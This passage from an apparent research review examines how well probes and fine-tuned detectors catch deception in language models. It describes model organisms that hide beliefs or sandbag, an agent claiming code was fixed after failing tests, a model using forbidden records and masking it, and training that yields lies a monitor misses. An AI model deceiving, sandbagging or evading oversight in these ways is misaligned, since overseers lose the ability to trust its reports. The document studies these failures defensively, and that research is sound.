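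Natarajan and colleagues had less success when they built the same probe for Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model. Its average AUROC over ten deception datasets was 0.689. On sandbagging it scored 0.518, close to chance. It scored 0.374 on a part of the MASK benchmark that pressures the model to misstate facts it knows, which means it ranked honest responses as more deceptive than lies more often than not.

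To find out what makes such a probe work, they trained 2,000 versions, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%.

They then looked for better instruction pairs. The best single pair, chosen on separate validation examples, raised the average AUROC by only 0.032, to 0.721. They also wrote pairs aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, forgery and concealment. Choosing the best of these for each dataset raised the average by 0.108, to 0.797. The largest gain was on the MASK facts, where a prompt about giving the convenient answer instead of the accurate one raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697.

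The gain of 0.108 is optimistic, because they chose each dataset's probe after seeing how all the probes had done on that dataset. The best of many probes will look good partly by luck. Luck doesn't explain the whole gain, though, because when they chose a probe using half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive, not the content of what the model says. The choice of facts had little effect, which does suggest that the subject of the easy examples hardly matters. But a probe that detected traces of the instruction, as Boxo warned, would also depend heavily on how the instruction was worded.

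In one of their examples, a model played a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation, and the original probe flagged its truthful answer as deceptive. They also suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested directly whether probes confuse honesty with obedience. They gave a model a simple sum, such as 7 + 6, and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then compared a correct answer that broke the rule, "(13)", with a wrong answer that followed it, "[11]". A probe that tracked truth would score the correct answer as more honest. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction-pair probe scored 0.170 on this test, so it usually preferred the obedient answer. Every other earlier probe they tried also scored below 0.5, except one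 that gave inverted rankings elsewhere.

### Four kinds of lie in Liars' Bench

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on a wider range of lies. Moustafa, Feser and Mai explain in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) that the benchmark classifies lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the belief is about, such as the world or the model itself. The benchmark's main result is that existing detectors fail on some kinds of lie, especially when a reader couldn't identify the lie from the conversation alone. In many settings, they did little better than guessing.

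Moustafa and colleagues trained probes for Mistral-Small-24B on direct fabrications from DolusChat, a collection of paired truthful and dishonest answers, and tested them on four of the benchmark's datasets. The table compares one of these, a logistic-regression probe that reads activations about two-thirds of the way through the model, with a probe trained on other examples from the dataset being tested. The second probe reads activations after a follow-up question about whether the model's answer was deceptive.

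| Dataset | The lie | Trained on fabrications | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The model is told to persuade the user of something false about itself | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | The model was trained to know the user's gender and denies knowing it | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | The model gives a different answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question than it gives in a neutral setting | 0.31 | 0.82 |
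| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The right-hand column shows that the activations usually contained enough information to separate lies from honest answers. Repeating the procedure on each dataset worked fairly well, but the trained detector transferred only to the convincing game, where the model also lies because a prompt tells it to.

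Moustafa and colleagues take the score of 0.13 to mean that the model represents direct fabrications and false denials of knowledge in opposite ways. The wording of the replies could explain at least some of this result. Al Zami and colleagues found that in Llama's version of the dataset, most of the lies are denials of knowledge and most of the honest answers are not. A probe that associated admissions of ignorance with honesty would therefore tend to rate the lies as more honest than the honest answers.

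The best layer also depended on the kind of lie. On harm-pressure choice, the same kind of probe scored 0.64 at a layer a fifth of the way through the model but 0.31 at the deeper layer. For the convincing game, the deeper layer was better. Tuning a procedure on an easy concept may therefore select a layer that works poorly for deception.

A larger test on the same benchmark in November 2026 gave similar results. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to detect lies in four models. The training lies were false answers that the models gave to true-or-false questions because a prompt told them to deceive. With the most data and full access to the activations, the detectors averaged 0.99 on new lies of this kind and 0.67 on other kinds. For Llama, the drop was smallest on the convincing game (0.18) and largest on harm-pressure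 choice (0.49).

More training data made the problem slightly worse. As Goyal and colleagues added examples, the detectors kept improving on instructed lies, but after about 560 examples they began to do worse on the other kinds of lie. The researchers suggest that the extra examples tuned the detectors to features of the training lies, possibly including the instruction to lie.

### Lies without an order to lie

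A model that deceives its developers will not have a prompt telling it to, so the difference between instructed and uninstructed lies matters more than most differences between kinds of lie. Luikham compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B. This comparison isolates the difference better than Liars' Bench does, because for both kinds of lie, every prompt gave the model a scenario and a true fact, and a user then asked about the fact.

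Probes transferred well from uninstructed to instructed deception, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.918 on uninstructed deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on uninstructed deception. But a probe that Luikham trained on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty recognised only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions.

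Steering worked better with directions derived from instructed deception than with directions derived from uninstructed deception. When the prompt told the model to fabricate, subtracting a direction derived from instructed examples cut the average fabrication rating from 92.8 to 6.9 out of 100, while one derived from uninstructed examples cut it only to 37.8. Even on uninstructed omissions, the direction from instructed examples did almost as well as one derived from those omissions.

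Luikham suggests that uninstructed deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them will also detect the obvious ones. In this account, instructed deception gives a more powerful steering direction because its signal is strong. Another possible reason is that noisier labels stopped the uninstructed probes from relying on quirks of the prompts. Either way, the best examples for detecting deception may not be the best for removing it. The result comes from one model, and another language model judged which of its uninstructed replies were deceptive.

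Lies a model is trained to tell are harder to detect than lies it is prompted to tell. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms to hide a behaviour, such as inventing citations, and deny it when asked. The instruction-pair probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in accuracy came from a threshold that no longer fitted.

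They then tested whether the training itself caused the poor results by prompting ordinary models to conceal the user's gender. The instruction-pair probe also did poorly on these models, so the kind of lie caused its failure. A different probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted models. Its median on the trained models was only 0.65, so training probably made the lies harder for that probe to detect.

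At least one study has a hopeful result for lies that no prompt asked for. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studies models that give untruthful answers on censored topics, and reports that probes detected these answers effectively and with little compute. Asking the model to classify its own answer also worked well.

### Fine-tuning language models to detect lies

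Probes read only a small part of what a model computes, so their failures might reflect the limits of a simple classifier. In August 2026, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues at Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme, tried a far more flexible detector in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They fine-tuned whole language models to judge whether a conversation contained a lie. These detectors did not read activations, so the results are only indirect evidence about probes.

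They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings designed to make models lie. In one setting, a chess program learned that its developers would shut it down if it played too well. In another, the model copied an answer marked with a star and then justified it without mentioning the star. In others, it played a company spokesperson or answered a user who held a mistaken opinion.

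The researchers labeled the examples by asking each question neutrally, asking it again under pressure and checking whether the two answers contradicted each other. GPT-5 then reviewed the apparent lies with access to the correct answers, and this review changed about 25% of the labels.

Researchers trained models from the Gemma 3 family to answer a simple question about each conversation, such as "Did you lie?" They used LoRA, a method that adds a small set of adjustable weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The models were trained on half of the kinds of lie and tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training, but levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the same model without this training. Neither longer training nor combining more datasets closed the gap.

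Whether a detector worked on a new kind of lie depended on how similar the conversations looked. A detector trained on models that falsely denied being able to produce ASCII art (pictures made of text characters) also worked on deliberately bad chess moves. Both involve pretending to lack an ability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play, even though both sets of examples came from the MASK benchmark.

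Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- The model may have no access to the reason for its own answer. If one process picks the starred answer and a separate one writes the justification, the model isn't concealing anything, and no amount of training will teach it to report what it can't detect. In support of this, untrained models judged conversations better when the question was about another AI than when it was about themselves.
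- Some of the labelled lies may be reflexes, or conditioned deception in the terms used here. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it because of how the user phrased the question. In the setting where models judged their own earlier messages, GPT-5's review changed 46% of the labels.
- The context may change what the model believes. A model playing a spokesperson may hold different beliefs for as long as it plays the part, in which case a detector trained on its answers learns to spot the change of context.

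The last two would mean that many of the examples were not lies. A perfect lie detector would then also have scored badly, so the poor transfer would be weaker evidence that different lies have nothing in common.

Probes can depend on format in a similar way. In a test on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each probe was trained on one of three datasets (role-play, insider trading or sandbagging). Each model's probes averaged between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the same dataset, but the average on the other two datasets was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. On sandbagging, all five role-play probes usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones, scoring between 0.157 and 0.273. The role-play dataset consists of free dialogue and the sandbagging dataset of multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have responded to format. Llama-3.3-70B had written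 all the answers, so the smaller models were also processing another model's lies rather than generating their own.

Reversing the probes' scores would have produced AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84 on sandbagging. But a researcher would need labelled examples of sandbagging to know that the scores needed reversing.

### Attempts to improve transfer

Yoo and Skapars trained a role-play probe on one of those five models, Llama-3.1-8B, and it scored 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 in the other test. Their probe used a layer about halfway through the model, while the other test used one just over a quarter of the way through, which may explain some of the difference. They raised the score further with subspace selection, which retrains the probe on a few of the directions along which the role-play data vary.

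It is hard to know which directions to keep. Yoo and Skapars tried keeping the directions that varied most, those the original probe relied on most, and those that best separated honest from deceptive answers in the new data. None of these rules reliably found the directions that transferred. Asking a language model to choose helped, but much more on insider trading than on sandbagging. Only five directions were useful for more than one of the three target datasets, so a selection that works for one kind of lie may not work for another.

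Another proposal, from Natarajan and colleagues, is for organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them most and train a probe for each, instead of seeking a universal detector. They tested this on artificial datasets covering 16 kinds of deception, where they knew the kind in advance. The matching probe beat the original instruction-pair probe on 12 of the 16 kinds, but was among the three best probes on only 8. Some probes worked on many kinds, which suggests that those kinds share a signal.

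Cooney and colleagues also tried the more varied training material from that study without matching it to a particular kind of lie. Median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Variety alone doesn't seem to help, and matching requires someone to predict how a model will deceive. Making that prediction is reasonable for a known problem such as sandbagging, but less so for a model that might invent a new strategy.

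A third idea is to train the detector on lies the model generates itself, instead of on text written for it (off-policy text). Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) compared the two using DolusChat in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. A detector trained on off-policy answers raised many false alarms on answers the model had generated. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a threshold low enough to catch nearly all the lies also led the detector to flag more than half of the truthful answers.

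However, detectors trained and tested on off-policy text had the fewest false alarms. The similarity between the training text and the text the detector later judged was what mattered. On-policy data help because a monitor in real use will judge the model's own answers, but they don't solve the problem of new kinds of lie. Hopkins and colleagues had suspected that off-policy training caused earlier failures, but their detectors still transferred poorly after training mainly on the models' own lies.

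Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained a detector on 612 simple true and false statements and tested it on DolusChat's lies. In two Llama models it transferred reasonably well, though with more false alarms than a detector trained on DolusChat itself. So a detector trained on a simple concept can transfer to a given kind of lie at least as well as one trained on a different kind of lie.

The strongest evidence for this comes from von Klinski and colleagues, who changed the easy examples so that obeying the prompt no longer always meant telling the truth. They used simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, and added questions for which the prompt ordered the model to give the wrong answer. They inserted both the right and the wrong answer after each of these prompts and labelled each answer by whether it was true. The obedient answer to the added questions was always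 false, so a probe that relied on obedience would misclassify them.

They tested their probe on false answers that models gave while playing 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They placed true and false answers after the same character description so that the probe couldn't rely on clues in the prompt. In Llama-3.3-70B, their probe scored 0.976, compared with 0.438 for the instruction-pair probe. A probe trained on simple facts in the same chat format, but without the contrary orders, scored 0.885, higher than every earlier probe except one trained on DolusChat (0.901). In two Gemma models, the new probe scored at least 0.900.

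Simple concepts have an advantage because researchers know which answers are true and can combine them with any instruction. Once researchers notice that a probe is relying on obedience, they can write examples in which obedience doesn't predict whether the answer is true. This would be much harder with real cases of strategic deception, even if researchers had some.

But they can only break the links they have noticed. In one of the Gemma models, the probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three tests for misleading cues, yet scored 0.171 on falsehoods told in character. A model that plays a flat-earther because the prompt asks it to also isn't trying to fool anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues count its answers as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Their probe therefore transferred from simple falsehoods to falsehoods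 told in character, which is further than most detectors have managed, but it hasn't been tested on a model that misleads people for a purpose of its own.

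## Whether success on deception could be recognised

Researchers can label a colour as red from the input alone, but to label a sentence as deceptive they need to know what the model believed and intended. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. If they are right, a procedure developed on colours could work on deception without anyone being able to tell.

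A transcript that looks deceptive may be mislabelled because the model was acting out of habit or playing a part, or because the prompt had changed what it believed.

### Strategy or habit

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. The stick insect, which cannot stop its body from misleading predators, is at the bottom. Conditioned deception comes next and includes the whining dog described earlier and the opossum, which instinctively plays dead when threatened. Strategic deception, such as the poker player's bluff, is at the top. Testing a detector for strategic deception requires examples from this level.

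It can be hard to tell which level a model has reached. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues in which one copy of a model summarised loan applications and another used the summaries to decide who got a loan. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which conveyed the information without triggering the monitor.

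The model might have planned this concealment, or training might have left it with a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities without understanding why. The summaries would look the same in both cases. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but they think only a careful investigation could settle it. One test would be to tell the model that nobody was checking the summaries. A model that had been hiding nationality on purpose might then start to mention it, whereas a habit would probably persist.

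### Playing a part

Chat models are trained to be honest, so researchers often get them to deceive by placing them in a story. In one MASK benchmark scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its character snapping to attention and then assured the President that everything was secure. MASK counts the answer as dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt, but the description of the character suggests that the model was writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone.

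Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see prompts from MASK and from real applications in actual use. All except Gemma rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than the real prompts. When asked who had probably written each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher for MASK but rarely did so for the real prompts. The question itself may have prompted these guesses, so they don't show that the model regarded the MASK scenarios as fiction while responding to them.

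The same doubt applies to the insider-trading scenario, where several of the probes described earlier did well. The model in that scenario plays a trading bot called Alpha, so a high score may show only that a probe can detect a model playing a liar.

A model may also say something false because it is trying to follow instructions. Prompts in an early version of a Liars' Bench dataset included a question about viruses, a warning that a correct answer would help the user build a bioweapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to explain this. Smith and colleagues think it was trying to compromise between refusing and answering as instructed.

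It is debatable whether a language model, like an actor, has a real character underneath its roles. The model learned to imitate many kinds of writer, and the helpful assistant may only be the character it plays most often. Safety depends on whether the model would drop a deceptive role once real harm was at stake, which is hard to test without real stakes.

### Lying or changing its mind

Many datasets label a model's answer under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model gave when asked the same question neutrally. This assumes that the pressure changes what the model says without changing what it believes.

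Smith and colleagues found a case where the assumption seems to fail. When they told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, they found it very difficult to get the model to admit to being Gemini. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", the model admitted it once told to stop role-playing. The plain statement seems to have changed the model's belief about its own identity. If so, its claim to be Qwen was a sincere mistake, although anyone comparing the claim with the model's usual answer would label it a lie.

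Prompts don't always have this effect. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed invented facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. On simple questions, the model acted on the fact as if it were its own knowledge only 9% of the time. When it went along with a fact, it almost always said the fact came from the prompt. They also translated activations from partway through the network into words, and words such as "false" and "wrong" came up far more often than when the prompt contained no invented fact.

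Smith and colleagues suspect that whether a model accepts a claim depends on how plausible the claim is, since Gemini accepted that it was Qwen but not that it was an obviously fictional character. If so, researchers would have to check every scenario separately for each model.

### Five ways around the problem

The most common workaround is to look for lies instead of deception, because a lie requires only a belief and a statement that contradicts it. Researchers can elicit lies more easily than strategic deception, and they don't need to know why the model lied. But all three labelling problems also apply to lies. A model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger may know the answers are wrong, answer by reflex, or believe that the trigger changes which answer is right.

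The definition also covers statements that could not fool anyone. Researchers at EleutherAI point to a reply that Liars' Bench counts as a lie. In it, the model correctly places Ankara in Turkey, says it will now give a deceptive answer for the exercise, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg.

Labels based on a single claim can miss other lies in the same answer. In another MASK scenario, a church has rodents and a visitor asks whether the staff know. The model answered that they did, so MASK marked the answer honest. But the answer also included an invented pest-control company and the claim that the rodents were nowhere near the sanctuary.

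Labels can also come from the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is little doubt that the answer is deceptive. Smith and colleagues consider this way of labelling sound for current models. However, it labels as honest any deception that the model doesn't write down. A detector might also score well by responding to the written plan and then miss a model that plans silently.

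Researchers can also train model organisms, which are models deliberately given a bad behaviour for study. This makes deception easy to produce, but ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model what to say and may not change what it believes. A more promising technique is to train the model on many invented documents that all treat a false claim as true. The researchers would then know what the model believed and could train it to deny that claim.

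Researchers would still have to check that the model had really accepted the claim. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested whether models used an implanted claim in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally like real knowledge. The technique worked for some claims but often failed for implausible ones. Making the training documents consistent and direct mattered more than making them realistic.

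Once a model has been trained to hide a belief, researchers can no longer discover the belief by asking. They can instead choose beliefs that also affect the model's other behaviour. For example, a model that thinks the user is a woman may deny knowing the user's gender but still tailor its advice to a woman.

A fourth option is to study deception that arises without a staged scenario, especially in agents that use tools. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, a call for datasets of lies, gives the example of a model that sees its tests fail and then reports that it has fixed the code. The test record is good evidence of what the model believed. But unstaged cases have more possible explanations, and a model may have learned to sound successful because training rewarded it. Smith and colleagues still think such behaviour is worth detecting, since it does harm whatever its cause.

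The last workaround is to hope that detectors trained on simple settings will also work on strategic deception. The same hope motivates starting with easy concepts. Smith and colleagues accept that this may happen, but developers would still need evidence of it before acting on an alarm. Success in detecting the concept of red or simple facts cannot provide that evidence. But a working detector might help produce it over time if investigators followed up its alarms and found independent signs of deception.

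### Organisms with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of model organisms with public weights and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The creators had often checked only that the models showed the behaviour. One team said its sandbagging models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". A model trained to believe that the user was female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time in new situations.

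The choice of base model may have contributed. Many of the model organisms are versions of Llama-3.3-70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself. Without any special training, it answered that it had a hidden objective and a goal it was not meant to disclose.

Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 organisms from two newer Qwen models that reason in writing. For each behaviour, they wrote a prompt describing it, collected the model's reasoning and answers under that prompt, and trained the model on the transcripts with the prompt removed. One organism believes the user is female. It uses feminine forms when it translates the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, but when asked the user's gender, it says it doesn't know. The researchers kept only lies where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

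The models might have been reciting this reasoning, since their training had included it, so the researchers gave some of them new tasks in which the belief mattered but the question didn't mention it. The gender organisms based on the older Qwen model acted on the belief in 60% of cases, and those based on the newer one did so in 78%. The organisms trained to do badly at maths reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

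As described earlier, the two activation probes did much worse on these organisms than on prompted lies. A third detector uses the probabilities of the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions. Its median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.50. A language model that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies that the reasoning revealed.

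Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors might contribute to a wider audit but cannot justify 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a particular goal.

A later result suggests that Cooney and colleagues' probes may have understated what activations reveal. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a probe trained on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, whereas the better of their two probes was trained on questions about which country a city is in. On seven of the same organisms, the new probe's median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the older one. However, the new probe was applied to the written reasoning as well as the lies. That reasoning showed the hidden goal, so the probe may have been detecting the written plan, at least in part.

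### Testing only the lies that someone can catch

Cooney et al. and Smith et al. both recognise a circularity in even careful verification. To show that a statement is a lie, researchers must show that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection, so every verified test set consists of lies that some method has already detected.

Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and its written reasoning reveals 60 of them. A new detector catches 54 of those 60 but only 10 of the other 40. Researchers can verify only the 60, so they report that the detector catches 90% of lies, although it catches 64%. A new detector would be most useful for the 40 lies they can't verify.

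Researchers can reduce the problem by verifying a belief in one part of the model's output and testing the detector on another. Cooney and colleagues verified beliefs from the reasoning, while their probes scored only the final answer or the reply to a follow-up question. But a belief that is clear in the reasoning may also be represented more clearly in the activations, and nobody knows how strong this connection is.

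Labelling errors can also make detectors look worse than they are. Cooney and colleagues ran an automated checker on the Llama data for one Liars' Bench dataset, and it disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers. They don't know how much this affects published results. A similar review changed about a quarter of the labels that Hopkins and colleagues had collected.

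None of this arises with the concept red, because researchers can label an input as red without first detecting red in the network. Simple facts are an intermediate case, because researchers can look up whether a statement is true but not whether the model believes it.

### Lies that a fact-checker can catch

Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) page describes a July 2026 contest in which 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector. Nine other teams were recruited to make the datasets. The organisers counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted a belief the model expressed consistently, including when it was under no pressure to lie. In one track, detectors could question the suspect model and use a smaller model as a judge, but had no access to the suspect's internals. In the other, they could also use its activations.

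Access to the activations made little difference. EleutherAI's team, which led for most of the month, averaged an AUROC of 0.926 without access and 0.945 with it on the contest's two validation sets. The team that overtook EleutherAI's on the last day reached about 0.95 and 0.97.

EleutherAI's method was largely fact-checking. The judge answered the question itself, split the suspect's reply into separate claims, and decided whether any were false or misleading. This worked because most of the lies contradicted common knowledge, such as a claim that hydrogen has the atomic number 2. Even the organisers' simple judge scored 0.961 on one of the two validation sets. On the other, it scored 0.53 to 0.61, and EleutherAI's more elaborate version raised this to 0.86 to 0.92.

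A judge model can score above chance at detecting lies when every reply is identical, unless its own knowledge of the questions is controlled for. EleutherAI researchers chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had always got wrong. They gave all 120 the same reply, which denied knowing the answer. Three judge models separated the false denials from the honest ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question itself separated them better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Among questions on which a judge's own knowledge was the same, its verdicts were no better than guessing.

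Models learn from much of the same text, so if one has learned a fact, others probably have too. This weakens the evidence from tests that use identically worded replies, including the tests of the knowledge direction described earlier. That direction could be detecting that an answer is widely known, which would not help when only the suspect model has the relevant information.

A strategic deceiver could lie about its own goals, or about an assessment that a weaker judge could not check. EleutherAI's researchers noticed this problem when they used AI agents for the contest, since an agent can mislead by how it weighs evidence without stating a clear falsehood. High scores in the contest are therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch this kind of deception.

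### Getting labels that researchers can trust

Some researchers who build lie detectors agree that the work is slow for the reasons Smith and colleagues give, but still think it can succeed. They argue that tests like those of Slocum and colleagues can measure whether a model believes many factual statements. Knowing that a model disbelieves what it is saying would also be useful, even if its motives remain unclear. This is a good reply for ordinary facts, but it is less convincing for a model's goals, where there is often no agreed way to find out what the model believes.

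To verify that a model holds a belief, researchers should test what follows from the belief, as the French translation does, in conditions as close as possible to those of the lie. They should also keep these tests out of training. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for acting on a fact from its prompt without mentioning the prompt. The model scored higher on several tests of belief, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that training against a measure makes that measure harder to trust. The model also abandoned the fact when challenged more often than models trained on documents about that one fact.

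Tests of whether an agent intends to deceive should vary what the listener knows. Suppose an agent reports that its code works after seeing the tests fail. Researchers could repeat the task after telling the agent that its supervisor will see the test results. An agent that lies strategically would then have little reason to lie, while one that reports success out of habit would probably still do so. Researchers would need several versions of the experiment, because any new prompt might also change what the agent believes or make it suspect a test.

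Given the circularity, researchers could instead verify lies by several independent methods and compare how well a detector does on lies that every method revealed with how well it does on lies that only one revealed. If it did much worse on the second group, it would probably do worse still on lies that no method could reveal.

Smith and colleagues also propose a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally capable models play a game that rewards lying, so each should win about half the time. If one gets a lie detector and starts winning more often, the detector must provide useful information. That information might still be specific to the game. In Werewolf, for example, players with a secret role have the most reason to lie, so a detector could succeed by recognising the role. Testing the detector on other games would help rule this out. But players expect lies in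 these games, so researchers would still have to test it on a model that lies to people who expect honesty.

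## Whether it matters that a model may conceal deception

Training rewards a colour network only for accurate colours, so the network has no incentive to make red hard for a probe to find. Deception, however, usually fails once someone notices it, so a model that aims to mislead its developers has a reason to avoid their detectors. Training can also favour undetected deception in a model that has no such aim, if it rewards lies that go unnoticed and penalises those that are caught. In either case, a method could work on red every time and still fail on deception for a reason that ordinary experiments with red would not reveal.

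### Three cases of concealment

In the simplest case, a model deceives someone but nothing makes the deception hard to detect in its activations. Most of the lies in the datasets described so far are probably like this, since neither the prompt nor the training gave the model a reason to keep the lie out of its activations. A probe may therefore detect deception that people miss. Anthropic describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that was told not to read certain database records, came across the answer to its task in them by accident, and submitted it without saying so. It also widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. Internal features associated with strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active as it did this.

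Training can also reward a model for going undetected, even if the model doesn't intend to hide anything. Stick insects look like twigs because predators ate the ones that didn't. If developers penalise every answer that a lie detector flags, they may end up with either an honest model or one whose lies the detector misses.

Finally, a model might deliberately hide its deception because it knows or suspects that someone is reading its activations. There is little sign of this so far. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found no long-horizon strategic deception or evasion of oversight by Mythos 5.1, though monitoring would miss any attempt that successfully evaded it.

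Researchers usually test interpretability methods for simple concepts on models that aren't hiding those concepts. They could also test models trained to evade detection, since training can reward hiding any concept, including red. A colour network can't hide a concept deliberately, because it has no information about being observed. A language model could hide a simple concept if a prompt told it to, but that would not show whether it would hide something for its own reasons.

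*A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, an essay that ranks interpretability problems by difficulty, points out that if a tool works only on models that don't hide anything, a clean result could mean either that there is nothing to find or that the model has hidden it. The essay rates deliberate hiding as a harder problem than training pressure, because training changes a network in small steps that researchers could learn to follow, while a deceptive model might plan as well as a person or better. On the other hand, training acts directly on the weights and uses far more computation than the model does when it runs.

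The same essay suggests checking for a precursor of deception, such as planning far ahead, instead of deception. This is like ruling out deception by checking for its components, except that the detectors would only have to work before the model became deceptive. Researchers would then have to keep the precursor from developing at all.

### Training with a lie detector

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what happens when developers use a lie detector to help decide which answers to reward. They built the DolusChat dataset for this purpose. Its lies contradict facts stated in the prompt, so the labels are almost as clear as those for a simple concept like red.

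Cundy and Gleave wanted to know whether models would become honest even when an undetected lie earned more than the truth. They trained a linear probe on 5% of the data and simulated reviewers who preferred a lie to the truth unless the probe flagged the lie. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2 points and a detected lie −1, so honesty was never the best possible policy.

How often the models lied depended partly on the probe's accuracy. One set of experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score best. When the probe caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models ended up lying in more than 85% of their answers, and the probe missed nearly all of these lies. With a probe that caught 95% of lies, a model lied in only 8% of its answers.

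Chance can't explain the high rate of lying. If every lie had a 70% chance of being caught, a lie would score 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 points on average, much less than telling the truth. Lying scored better than the truth only because some lies were more likely than others to get past the probe, and training could find those lies among the models' own attempts.

The second factor was exploration. Models that learned from a fixed set of answer pairs, without trying out answers of their own, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of probe accuracy.

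The third factor was how close the model stayed to the starting model. The reinforcement learning maximised R − βD, where R is the reward, D (the KL divergence) measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a high β reduced lying to near zero, while a β below 0.05 led to undetected lies about 90% of the time. With a probe that caught about 90% of lies, β mattered much less.

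Cundy and Gleave used a single dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and they drew their training and test examples from the same source. Their probe read the original model's activations, not those of the model being trained, so the results don't show whether a model's internal representations would change under the same pressure. They do show that a detector's accuracy before training can be a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. Training with a probe that caught 70% of lies in an ordinary test produced models that lied most of the time.

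### Whether anchoring avoids the pressure

Fraser replies that anchoring adds no pressure to hide a concept. This is right about the anchor itself, but other parts of training could add that pressure. If another reward favoured undetected deception, the anchor would have to compete with it.

The anchor also pulls only on labelled examples. That was enough for red because the network kept unlabelled reds close to labelled ones. With deception, the unlabelled examples would include lies that had fooled the labellers, and the network might not represent these near the labelled ones. The version that reserves a dimension for the concept also pushes unlabelled examples away from it. The colour experiments didn't reward the network for hiding red, so they can't show whether anchoring would work if it were rewarded for hiding a concept.

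### Knowledge that a deceiver needs

FAR.AI's deception team gives a more general reply in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. A model could learn to answer "No" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned. But to lie only when it won't be caught, or to invent plausible excuses, it probably has to keep track of the truth and of the fact that it is deceiving someone. A detector could use this knowledge, which the model can't give up without becoming worse at deception.

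FAR.AI's later experiments in *Telling FIBS* support this reply. The probes learned mainly from lies that a reader could spot, such as an answer that contradicts something earlier in the conversation. The researchers then tested the probes on lies that nobody could identify from the transcript. In one test, two model organisms denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. With the written reasoning removed, a probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

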